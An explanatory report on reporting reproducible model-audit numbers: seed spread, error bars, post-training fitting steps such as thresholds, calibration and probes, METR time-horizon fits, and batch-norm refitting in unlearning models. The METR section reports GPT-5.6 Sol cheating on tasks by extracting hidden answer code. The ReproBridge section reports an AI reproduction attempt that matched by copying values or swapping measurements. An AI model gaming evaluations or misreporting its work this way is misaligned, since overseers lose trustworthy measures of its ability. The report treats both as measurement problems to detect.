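# Reporting model-audit numbers so that others can reproduce them: training-seed spread, noise budgets and fitting procedures

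## What a published audit number claims, and why a repeat can differ

In a model audit, someone measures how a trained machine-learning model behaves and publishes the result as evidence for a claim about the model. The result is usually a number, called an *audit number*, such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly, its accuracy on data that its developer tried to make it forget, or a detector's error rate. The auditor often compares this number with a threshold to decide whether the model passes. Anyone who wants to rely on the number or dispute it needs to be able to reproduce it and judge whether a difference between two values is real.

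In an invented example, a software firm releases a *checkpoint*, one saved state of a trained model, that sorts customers' messages into complaints and everything else. An auditor labels 500 messages by hand, runs the checkpoint on them and counts 400 correct answers. The audit number is 80%, so the model passes the 78% pass mark. A month later another team runs the same checkpoint on the same 500 messages, counts 387 correct answers (77.4%), and reports a fail. A reader cannot tell from the two figures alone whether the gap of 2.6 percentage points (pp) comes from luck or from a difference in how the teams ran the test.

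### The checkpoint claim and the recipe claim

It also matters whether the 80% describes one checkpoint, which is a single file of weights, or the *recipe*, the training procedure that produced that file and could produce others. If the firm retrains its model every quarter, its customers probably care more about whether the recipe produces models that score 80%, since next quarter they will be using a different file.

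In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a single model file, which they call the artifact, from the recipe that produced it, which they call the procedure. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google on which thousands of papers had reported, mostly from a handful of released checkpoints. To see how much one artifact's results can differ from those of others made by the same procedure, they trained 25 BERT models and changed only the *training seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, here the initial weights and the order of the training examples. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25. It beat all of them on one task (QQP) and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test (SQuAD). They could not match the original training setup exactly, so chance may not explain all of these differences.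 Still, a researcher who had only the original file could not have known which of its scores were typical.

A claim about a recipe is therefore a claim about the average score over all the seeds the developer might have used, and one checkpoint gives the score for only one of those seeds. A larger test set does not make up for the missing seeds. The claim needs several training runs and a figure for the *seed spread*, which is how much the score varies across runs that differ only in their seed. These runs can take a lot of compute. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

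A claim about one released checkpoint doesn't need to include training-seed spread. The seed was fixed before the audit began, and the weights stay the same however many times someone runs the test. Seed spread would describe checkpoints trained with other seeds, which the firm did not release and the auditor did not test.

Auditors also have to choose which kind of accuracy to report. NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 explains that the two need different error bars, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Together with the distinction between checkpoint and recipe, this gives a short list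 of what can change the number in the invented case.

| Source of variation | Checkpoint, on these 500 messages | Checkpoint, on messages like these | Recipe, on messages like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices while the model answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Which messages the auditor happened to draw | no | yes | yes |
| Training seed | no | no | yes |
| Differences in the test procedure | yes | yes | yes |

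Fitting steps also belong in every column if a repeat redoes them. A *fitting step* estimates something from data after the weights are final, such as a decision threshold, and the published number depends on that estimate.

The table rules out two explanations for the 2.6 pp gap in the firm's dispute. Both teams used the same checkpoint and the same 500 messages, so neither the training seed nor the draw of messages can explain it. If the model also gives the same answer whenever it reads the same message, as a simple classifier does apart from small rounding differences between computers, then chance can explain almost none of the gap, and the teams must have done something differently.

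### What counts as a repeat

Metrologists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. NIST's *TN 1297* (1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions, with the same procedure, observer, instrument and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when conditions change, and a valid statement of it must specify which conditions changed.

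Computer scientists use "reproduced" more narrowly. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines a result as reproduced when a different team obtains it, to a stated precision, using the original authors' materials. If the team builds everything itself, the result is replicated. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so its older badges use them the other way round.

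The computing sense of "reproducibility" is the practical one for an audit, but auditors should still state the conditions of a repeat, as metrologists demand. "We reproduced the 80% with the same checkpoint and messages, on different hardware, with our own scoring script" is more useful than "We reproduced the 80%" because someone whose own attempt fails can see where to look for the cause. ACM's "stated precision" is also needed, because someone has to state how close a repeat must be to count as a match. That figure is the *noise budget*, the size below which a difference does not count as an effect.

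Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a preprint on reproducing machine-learning experiments, write the result of any attempt as

Y = μ + D + ε

Here Y is the value that the attempt produces, and μ is the expected value of the statistic when someone carries out the specified experiment faithfully. D is the shift in that expectation when the attempt departs from the specification, and ε is random variation around the shifted value, with a mean of zero. The published score is also one Y, so it may contain its own ε and, if the original auditor departed from the specification, its own D.

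Repeating the test reduces only the effect of ε. The average of n independent runs is μ + D plus the average of n values of ε. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the average of ε has standard deviation σ/√n. D is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose the firm's model picks its answers partly at random, so that σ is 1 pp, and the second team's script cuts long messages short, which lowers the score by 2.6 pp. One run might give 76% or 79%. The average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 pp and will land very near 77.4%. A hundred runs would estimate 77.4% more precisely, but that is still 2.6 pp below the number the team set out to check. This matches NIST's definition of systematic error as the mean of infinitely many measurements under repeatability conditions, minus the true value.

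D can be large even when the code reports no error. In one code release that Wang and colleagues examined, the data loader assigned all 10,000 validation images to a single class without an error message. The released code gave a validation loss (a measure of error, lower being better) of 8.898. With the correct labels the loss was 2.288, compared with 2.303 in the paper. In another release, nobody had specified how to combine four distances into one figure. A coding agent reported their sum, which was 60, while their mean was 15.

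Five people independently tried to reproduce 1,463 measurements from 36 machine-learning papers, starting from the papers' released code. For 1,029 of the measurements, the published value was compatible with theirs. Another 183 ran to the end but disagreed with the published value, and the rest could not be verified because of missing materials, broken code or limits on computing and access. These counts rest on the assumption that D was zero in the five reference runs. Wang and colleagues had the reproducers check each other's setups against the paper, which helps, but five people who start from the same code can still repeat the same mistake.

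A repeat can also match the published number without reproducing the measurement. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the 1,029 compatible tasks from the raw code, 869 of its results matched numerically. One automated auditor rejected 173 of those for faults such as copying a value or substituting a different measurement, and another rejected 119.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

D can be large even without a bug. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. The scores were 62.7% and 99.9%.

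The main difference lay in the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and passes its moves back. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The two headline scores differ in a further setting, the reasoning effort, which was "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. Holding effort fixed does not close the gap:

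| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 pp |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 pp |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 pp |

Both harnesses have a valid use. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test a model with the context-management features its maker designed for it. Each has its own μ. D appears when somebody treats a score from one as a repeat of, or a rival to, a score from the other. This happened in a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness is 62.7%, still far ahead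 of Sol's, but about 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the change of test conditions. OpenAI had already made this sensitivity public in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described what retained reasoning and compaction did for Sol.

### Error from the choice of test items

The firm's customers will mostly send messages that are not among the auditor's 500. Once the claim extends to those, the draw of test items adds to ε, and here a standard formula exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to imagine that the questions in a test are a random sample from an unseen, infinite super-population of questions. Each answer is right (1) or wrong (0). If the model would get a proportion p of the whole population right, a single answer has variance p(1−p), and the average of n independent answers has variance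 p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

In practice, auditors use the observed score as an estimate of p. For a score of 80% on 500 messages, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 pp. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval of ±3.5 pp, or 76.5% to 83.5%. This interval includes the pass mark of 78%, so the same checkpoint could quite easily have failed on a fresh sample of 500 messages, even if nobody made a mistake. Halving the width of the interval would take 2,000 messages.

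Miller argues for printing such error bars because developers habitually put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is more than noise. He proposes reporting every score with its standard error and the number of questions. In his invented example, a lead of 2.5 points on a 5,000-question mathematics test is statistically significant, while a lead of 3.1 points on a 164-question coding test is not. The argument seems sound, though it assumes that the questions come from a super-population. If the auditor took all 500 messages from one week in March, the formula does not account for a different mix of complaints in December.

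The simple standard error also assumes that the items are independent. Often they are not, because several questions may concern one passage of text, or one template may supply many variants. Miller recommends a standard error that allows for such clusters. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, it was about three times as large as the simple one. The preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect directly with one small mathematics model. The standard deviation of the score from draw to draw was 2.7 pp when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 pp when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The simple 95% interval was hardly any wider in the second case, and it contained the true score only 51% of the time. An auditor whose 500 messages come from 50 customers should publish both counts.

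Miller's interval can also be unreliable on small test sets, because it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it below a few hundred items. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is probably tolerable for most audits, though they regard it as a serious failure. The interval behaves worse when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because p(1−p) is then zero and the interval has zero width.

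Audit numbers are often close to 0% or 100%, since a good detector should have an error rate near zero. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 clean files, the simple formula gives 0% ± 0, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 3.7%, a much weaker but more accurate claim. Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the simple formula with either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The choice hardly matters at 400 correct out of 500, where the Wilson interval runs from 76.3% to 83.3%.

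An auditor therefore starts by writing down the procedure, including every fitting step, and uses it to reproduce the checkpoint's published numbers before changing anything. The auditor then measures the variation that bears on the claim, including seed spread if the claim is about a training recipe, and sets the noise budget from it. After that, the auditor decides on a pass or a fail and writes the record that goes beside the number.

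## Listing every step fitted after training

Fitting steps are a good first place to look for the cause of the 2.6 percentage-point gap in the firm's dispute, because a second team that repeats them with other data or another library will get somewhat different values.

An auditor can find these steps by working back from the published number to the weights and checking whether each quantity along the way would change if someone drew the data behind it again. Suppose the firm's classifier gives every message a score between 0 and 1. Before release, the firm stored the weights at lower precision, using a tool that chose the scaling factors. The firm then rescaled the scores so that they could be treated as probabilities. Finally, the auditor used 200 other messages to choose the score above which a message counts as a complaint. The 80% depends on all three fitting steps, but a reader wouldn't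 learn about any of them from a sentence like "we evaluated the released checkpoint on 500 messages".

Steps fitted after training can occur in the model, the readout or the analysis. In the model, they produce *deployed state*, meaning fitted values that a checkpoint uses when it runs but that were not set by a gradient step. The readout turns the model's outputs or internal activations into a score or a decision. The analysis combines many of these scores or decisions into a single number.

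| Where | Fitting step | What it estimates | From which data | What a reader needs to refit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Normalization statistics | Mean and variance of internal features | Inputs passed through the network, usually training data | The inputs, their order and number, the update rule |
| Model | Quantization scales | The range that the low-precision numbers must cover | The weights, often with some sample inputs | The sample inputs, the number of bits, the tool and its version |
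| Readout | Probe weights | How to predict a property from activations | Activations with labels | The exact checkpoint, tokenizer and prompt; the layer, labels, penalty and seed |
| Readout | Choice of probe checkpoint | When to stop training the probe | A validation split of the probe's data | The selection criterion, the split, the library version |
| Readout | Calibration temperature or map | A rescaling that brings scores into line with observed frequencies | Held-out labelled examples | Those examples and the loss that the fit minimizes |
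| Readout | Decision threshold | The score above which a detector raises an alarm | Held-out examples, often only harmless ones | Their scores, the target rate, the rule for ties |
| Analysis | Success curve | How success falls as tasks get harder | Pass or fail for each attempt, and a difficulty for each task | All attempts, difficulties, weights, penalty terms and scoring rules |
| Analysis | Pooled index | An ability for each model and a difficulty for each test | Scores of many models on many tests | The full table of scores and the list of models in the fit |

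Some steps in this table can matter much more than others. A step fitted on a million examples may give almost the same value every time, while one fitted on 200 may give noticeably different values.

### A threshold that rests on two messages

Suppose an auditor wants a detector of malicious messages to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The auditor runs it on 200 harmless messages and sets the threshold between the second- and third-highest scores, so that two of the 200, or exactly 1%, score above it. But the threshold depends on a few unusual messages, and another 200 would contain different ones.

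A standard result gives a range for the true false-positive rate. If the n scores are a random sample without ties, the share of all harmless messages that would score above the k-th highest follows a Beta(k, n−k+1) distribution, however the scores are distributed. For the second-highest of 200 scores, this is Beta(2, 199), which has 2.5% of its probability below 0.12%. For the third-highest, it is Beta(3, 198), which has 2.5% of its probability above 3.6%. The threshold sits between these two scores, so the true rate will fall between 0.12% and 3.6% at least 95% of the time. These are also the limits of the exact 95% binomial interval for two events in 200.

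A customer who expects 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless messages could therefore get as few as 12 or more than 350. Two auditors could correctly follow the same written instructions and arrive at true false-alarm rates of 0.4% and 2.5%. With 2,000 harmless messages, 20 of them above the threshold, the range narrows to 0.6% to 1.5%.

Publishing the threshold's value lets others run the same detector without refitting anything, but it doesn't help with the next checkpoint, whose scores may be on a different scale.

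### Rescaled scores and fixed thresholds

Differences in scale can come from calibration. The most common method uses a single number, the *temperature* T. In a two-class classifier, the score is 1/(1+e^(−z)), where z is the model's log-odds for "complaint". Calibration replaces z with z/T and picks the T that minimizes log loss on held-out labelled examples. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the model's probability for the correct label.

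Dividing by T keeps the messages in the same order and leaves accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 unchanged, but it can change decisions at any other cutoff. A message with z = 2.5 has a score of 0.92. With T = 1.5 its score is 0.84, so a detector with a cutoff of 0.9 stops flagging it, although z is unchanged. When an auditor compares two checkpoints at a cutoff of 0.9, part of the difference may come from their temperatures.

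In the preprint *A Free Knob*, Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) measured how large this part can be in released models that forecast rain from radar images. Such forecasts are usually scored by dividing each image into blocks and checking whether the highest value in each block reaches a fixed threshold. The score is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. A model that puts a storm in the right place but predicts its peak too low will miss blocks. At the highest threshold, one released model predicted only about 17% as many events as occurred.

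For each model, Munim and colleagues fitted a map that matches the distribution of forecast values to the distribution of observed values. They fitted it on storms outside the half that they used for scoring. The map is called a "free knob" because anyone can adjust it without retraining the model. It can't reverse the order of any two pixels, so a gain from the map is not evidence that the model places rain better.

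Two independently trained checkpoints of one architecture differed in score by −29.5% before an adjustment fitted after training and by +5.3% after it. The adjustment changed the sign of 64 of the 450 pairwise comparisons among six systems. In a published comparison, calibration alone removed 88% to 106% of the advantage that a system called CasCast had over the simpler model it builds on, depending on which of three controls was used.

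The adjusted score isn't automatically the right one. CasCast's remaining advantage changes sign depending on how much calibration each system gets, so the calibration procedure is itself a fitting step that needs reporting. Still, the comparison is more informative when both systems are calibrated the same way. The effect occurs only when the threshold is fixed in advance and the model's output is badly calibrated at that threshold. In image segmentation, where the predicted frequencies already matched the real ones, calibration changed almost nothing.

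Rescaling also makes no difference when the decision depends only on rank. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) rank a language model's answers by a confidence score and send the lowest-scoring 5% to a reviewer. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same answers in that 5%. An auditor can therefore ignore the temperature when reporting errors caught at a fixed review budget, but not when reporting errors among answers scoring above 0.9.

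### Probes that hardly move and probes that mislead

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's internal activations. Auditors use probes to test whether a model still contains information that its answers don't reveal.

Refitting some probes should barely change the result. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, and others to predict frames from a simulation of moving discs. They then fitted probes to read the board or the discs' positions from the networks' activations, using about 1.2 million pairs of activation and true state. A linear probe here has 513 coefficients for each output. When least squares estimates p coefficients from n independent examples, the estimation raises the prediction error by a fraction of roughly p/n, here about 0.04%. Positions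 from the same game are similar, so the effective n is smaller, but even if each 60-move game counted as one example, the increase would be under 3%.

That is a textbook estimate for the linear probes, and it does not replace refitting them. Brodjian and colleagues offer some evidence in the same direction. Their main results use one training seed per variant, but they also retrained each variant from three seeds on a shorter schedule and found limited variation. A retrained network needs new probes, so this comparison includes any variation from refitting.

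A stable probe score does not guarantee that changing activations along the probe's directions will change a network's predictions as intended. A probe could read the state well in all of the networks studied, but this intervention failed in several of them.

In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the choice of probe checkpoint changed the conclusion. Some image classifiers have adjustable internal paths, and *routing* is the record of which paths an input took and their weights. Probes given both routing and the classifier's confidence often predict its mistakes better than probes given confidence alone. Researchers commonly take this as evidence that routing contains additional information about errors.

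Liang and colleagues tested whether probes would show a gain from routing values when none existed. They kept the real confidence and routing values but replaced the record of right and wrong answers with random labels drawn from a formula that uses only confidence. Routing could add no information about these labels beyond confidence, so any gain was a false positive. A small neural-network probe showed a gain in 528 of 1,920 evaluations (27.5%), while a linear probe showed none. Because the evaluations reuse the same label draws, the 27.5% rate applies only to this benchmark.

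The fault came from early stopping, which was switched on in scikit-learn, the Python library used for the neural probe. Early stopping holds out a tenth of the training data, here about 400 examples, checks accuracy on it after every pass through the rest (an *epoch*), and keeps the weights with the best accuracy. But Liang and colleagues scored the finished probes by log loss and a similar measure. Accuracy counts a probability of 0.51 for the correct label the same as one of 0.99, while their log losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

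To confirm the cause, they trained each probe once for 100 epochs and took two checkpoints from the same run, one chosen by accuracy and the other by log loss. The accuracy checkpoints gave false gains in 50 of 120 cases, and the log-loss checkpoints gave none. For the confidence-only probe, the accuracy checkpoint came at epoch 18 on average and the log-loss checkpoint at epoch 56. For the probe that also received routing, the averages were 37 and 42. Routing had seemed to help mainly because the confidence-only baseline had been stopped too early. Random noise in place of routing appeared to help just as well, in 80 of 120 cases with the accuracy checkpoints and in none with the log-loss checkpoints.

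They then reran all 1,920 evaluations with the corrected criterion, and all 528 false gains disappeared. But the corrected criterion also missed real effects. When they planted a weak routing signal in the data, it detected the signal in none of 20 attempts in each of two settings. A different test, which compares the observed gain with gains from reshuffled routing, detected it in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. An auditor who corrects a selection rule therefore has to rerun the analysis, and should also check that it can still detect a known effect.

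The two papers' probes differ in sample size (1.2 million examples against 5,000), which certainly matters, but also in how they are fitted. Least squares has a single solution and no stopping point to choose, whereas a neural probe has a candidate solution for each epoch, and either a person or a default setting has to select one.

A probe's fitting data also limit where its score applies. Gulati and Wunder selected the attention heads (parts of a language model's layers) that best separated right from wrong answers, then fitted a probe to those heads' activations. Both steps used only the training split, and both belong in the inventory. On new answers to the same kind of mathematics problem, reviewing 5% of answers chosen using the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than reviewing 5% chosen using the model's own verdict. When they fitted the probe on one mathematics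 dataset and tested it on another, it ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably for all three models, whichever dataset it was fitted on. Numerical precision and the allowed answer length changed along with the dataset, so any of these changes could be the cause.

Gulati and Wunder also added a check that other auditors could easily copy. Their code compares the checkpoint, tokenizer and prompt with those that produced the recorded verdict, and stops if anything differs. Without this check, a shift of one position in the text could match an answer with the wrong activations, and no error message would appear.

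### What a bootstrap misses when it keeps the fit

Auditors often use a bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They draw examples at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a set of the same size, and compute the score on it. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the spread of the scores estimates how much the original score would vary with a new sample of examples.

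Liang and colleagues did this 2,000 times for their probes, but kept the probes' predictions fixed throughout. They point out that the resulting intervals leave out the variability from refitting. If S is the score and F the fit that it depends on, the variance of S has two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | F)] + Var(E[S | F])

E[Var(S | F)] is the variance from the test examples with the fit held fixed, and Var(E[S | F]) is the variance from the fit. A bootstrap that doesn't repeat the fit estimates only the first. If the test examples contribute a standard deviation of 1 pp and the fit contributes 1.5 pp, the total is √(1 + 2.25), or 1.8 pp, and the bootstrap interval is little more than half as wide as it should be.

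A *refitting bootstrap* estimates both parts. In each repetition, the auditor also draws a new artificial set from the fitting data, repeats every fitting step on it, including the choice of checkpoint and threshold, and runs the refitted procedure on a resampled test set. The auditor has to split the data before resampling, or copies of one example can end up in both the training and validation parts and make the probe look better than it is. An artificial set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so refitted probes tend to be slightly worse than the original, which makes the spread of their scores more useful than the average.

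The method works poorly for a threshold near the edge of the data. In the detector example, nearly every resampled threshold would fall among the same few top scores, and none could exceed the highest score. The Beta calculation is easier and more reliable in such cases.

The right interval depends on the claim, as it does when choosing between claims about a checkpoint and a recipe. Suppose the auditor tests the detector, with its threshold fixed, on 10,000 new harmless messages and it flags 250 of them. The false-positive rate is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 2.8%. Anyone who will use this detector with this threshold can rely on that interval without refitting. The interval is too narrow for someone who will set a new threshold from another 200 messages, who should expect a true rate anywhere from 0.12% to 3.6%.

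Bootstrapping won't reveal a bad fitting rule, because every refit applies the same rule. Liang and colleagues' confidence-only evaluations used new random labels and newly fitted probes in each draw. For the worst-affected of the six classifiers, the false gain appeared in all 100 draws.

Auditors can also test an interval directly by simulating data where the answer is known, running the whole procedure many times and counting how often the interval contains that answer. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) does this for a statistical test adapted from brain recordings to language models. The preprint treats fitting as one of five choices that users of such a test must declare. In 12,000 simulated datasets that varied smoothly, the adapted test never wrongly reported two separate states. However, its nominal 95% interval covered its target in fewer than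 90% of datasets in six of twelve settings. A repair is in development but has no coverage result yet. A low rate of wrong decisions evidently doesn't guarantee accurate coverage, so auditors who adopt a refitting bootstrap should run this kind of check on it too.

### How METR reads a time horizon off a curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known numbers produced by an analysis fit, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model several times on a suite of about 230 tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to all the results, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

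METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the curve for each model as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of similar tasks is weighted by one over the square root of the family's size.

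The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so an error in the slope affects both.

Until 3 March 2026, an error in METR's code made it maximize 10 times the weighted log-likelihood minus β², rather than the log-likelihood alone. The subtracted term penalizes steep slopes, so every curve was slightly too flat.

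A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its results constrain the curve mainly at task lengths shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose they show that the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. With β = 1, the curve reaches 50% at 3 × 4 = 12 hours. With β = 0.9, the curve is flatter and reaches 50% at 3 × 4^(1/0.9), or about 14 hours. For a weak model, most results come from tasks longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve lowers the horizon. When METR refitted the curves with a negligible penalty, without rerunning any tasks, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

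METR's intervals already come from a refitting bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. They are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, and most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried stay inside them. The alternatives still move the central estimate considerably. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, had the longest horizon in March 2026 and was the most sensitive:

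| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for noise in the human times (very uncertain) | 7 h 38 min |

Counting short tasks as successes improves the model's record but shortens its estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted slope and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the slope can steepen and the 50% point moves back towards shorter tasks. An auditor who publishes a number from a fitted curve should try a change of this sort, since a score that falls when the results improve is a sign that it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

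Others have questioned different parts of the fit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to replace METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post whose code is almost entirely AI-written, treated the human times as uncertain, which widened the intervals for horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend seems more robust than any single horizon estimate.

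METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the others' horizons. In a pooled index, a new model can shift the published values of old ones if all models share a slope or if the fit estimates task difficulties from every model's results. Reproducing such an index requires the results of every model in the fit. Reproducing a horizon also requires the same task suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. A horizon from the new suite is therefore not a repeat of one from the old suite.

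METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a choice made before the fit begins. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) gives three horizons from the same runs:

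| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| As successes | over 270 h | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval in the middle row is very wide. The standard method's interval, from 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates, because resampling tasks and attempts does not change the scoring rule.

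METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its standard method also depends on finding the cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores. To refit the curve, a reader would need those decisions for each run, along with the task lengths and the code.

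## A full example: refitting batch-normalization statistics in released unlearning models

Normalization statistics are easy to overlook as a fitting step because they are stored in the checkpoint file and load with the weights. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move per Checkpoint* (preprint, September 2026), Shen and Li refitted these statistics in released image classifiers without changing any weights. Accuracy on the data that the model was meant to forget rose by more than 1.2 pp in 47 of 221 checkpoints. Auditors can adapt the procedure to other kinds of deployed state.

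### What an unlearning audit compares

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, for instance because a user wants their data deleted. The surest way is to train a new model from scratch without those examples. Wichert and Sikdar, in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, explain that today's datasets and models are too large for this, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model to make it behave as much like a retrained one as possible. Most practical methods are only approximate, and Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that only experiments can show how well they work.

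An audit usually reports three accuracies. Forget accuracy is the share of correct answers on the removed examples, retain accuracy is the share on the training examples that the developer kept, and test accuracy is the share on examples that the model never trained on. If a model has forgotten a random sample of its training images, it should do about as well on them as on unseen images. MU-Bench, a public collection of unlearned models, therefore accepts a checkpoint as successful when its forget and test accuracies differ by at most 5 percentage points. Other audits compare the unlearned model with a *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch without the removed data. Retraining is feasible for the small image classifiers that researchers use to study unlearning.

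### The statistics inside the checkpoint

Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which puts each channel (one internal feature of the network) on a common scale:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the channel's value, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, gradient steps update γ and β like any other weights, while μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. A finished model may have to classify a single image, so it uses a stored mean and variance instead.

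The software usually collects these stored values as a moving average during training. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned intrusion detectors, gives the update after each batch as

μ ← (1 − m)μ + mμ_B

where μ_B is the batch's mean and m is 0.1 by default. The variance follows the same rule. After k batches, the original value has a weight of only (1 − m)^k, which for m = 0.1 is 12% after 20 batches and 0.5% after 50. Even a short unlearning run can therefore replace the stored statistics almost completely.

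Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, encountered this problem while developing an unlearning method. They removed one class of images at a time, so each batch of removed data contained a single class, and the stored statistics soon described mainly that class. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell to 21.6% within a few hundred iterations. They solved the problem by freezing the statistics during unlearning.

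Freezing the statistics carries a different risk. If the weights then change, the stored mean and variance become *stale*, meaning that they describe activations the network no longer produces. A moving average can also be stale because it includes values from earlier weights.

The retrained reference and the unlearned checkpoint in an audit therefore get their batch-normalization statistics in different ways. The reference's statistics come only from kept data, while the checkpoint's may be the original model's or a moving average collected while the unlearning run was changing the weights. None of the releases that Shen and Li measured records which images, image processing or averaging rule produced the statistics.

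### The refit, step by step

Shen and Li found only two releases with per-checkpoint results that an outsider could reproduce. One was MU-Bench, from which they took ResNet image classifiers that had unlearned part of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The other, Unlearning Comparator, contains CIFAR-10 models that had unlearned one whole class, along with a retrained reference model for each of the ten classes.

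They first *anchored* each checkpoint, meaning they tried to reproduce its published numbers before changing anything. They kept the 263 checkpoints whose accuracies came within 2 pp of the published values. Nearly all the excluded checkpoints came from a method called SalUn. On MU-Bench, SalUn's retain and test accuracies reproduced almost exactly, but its forget accuracy did not, probably because MU-Bench had scored a different set of removed images. Without anchoring, they could easily have drawn conclusions from a forget accuracy measured on the wrong images.

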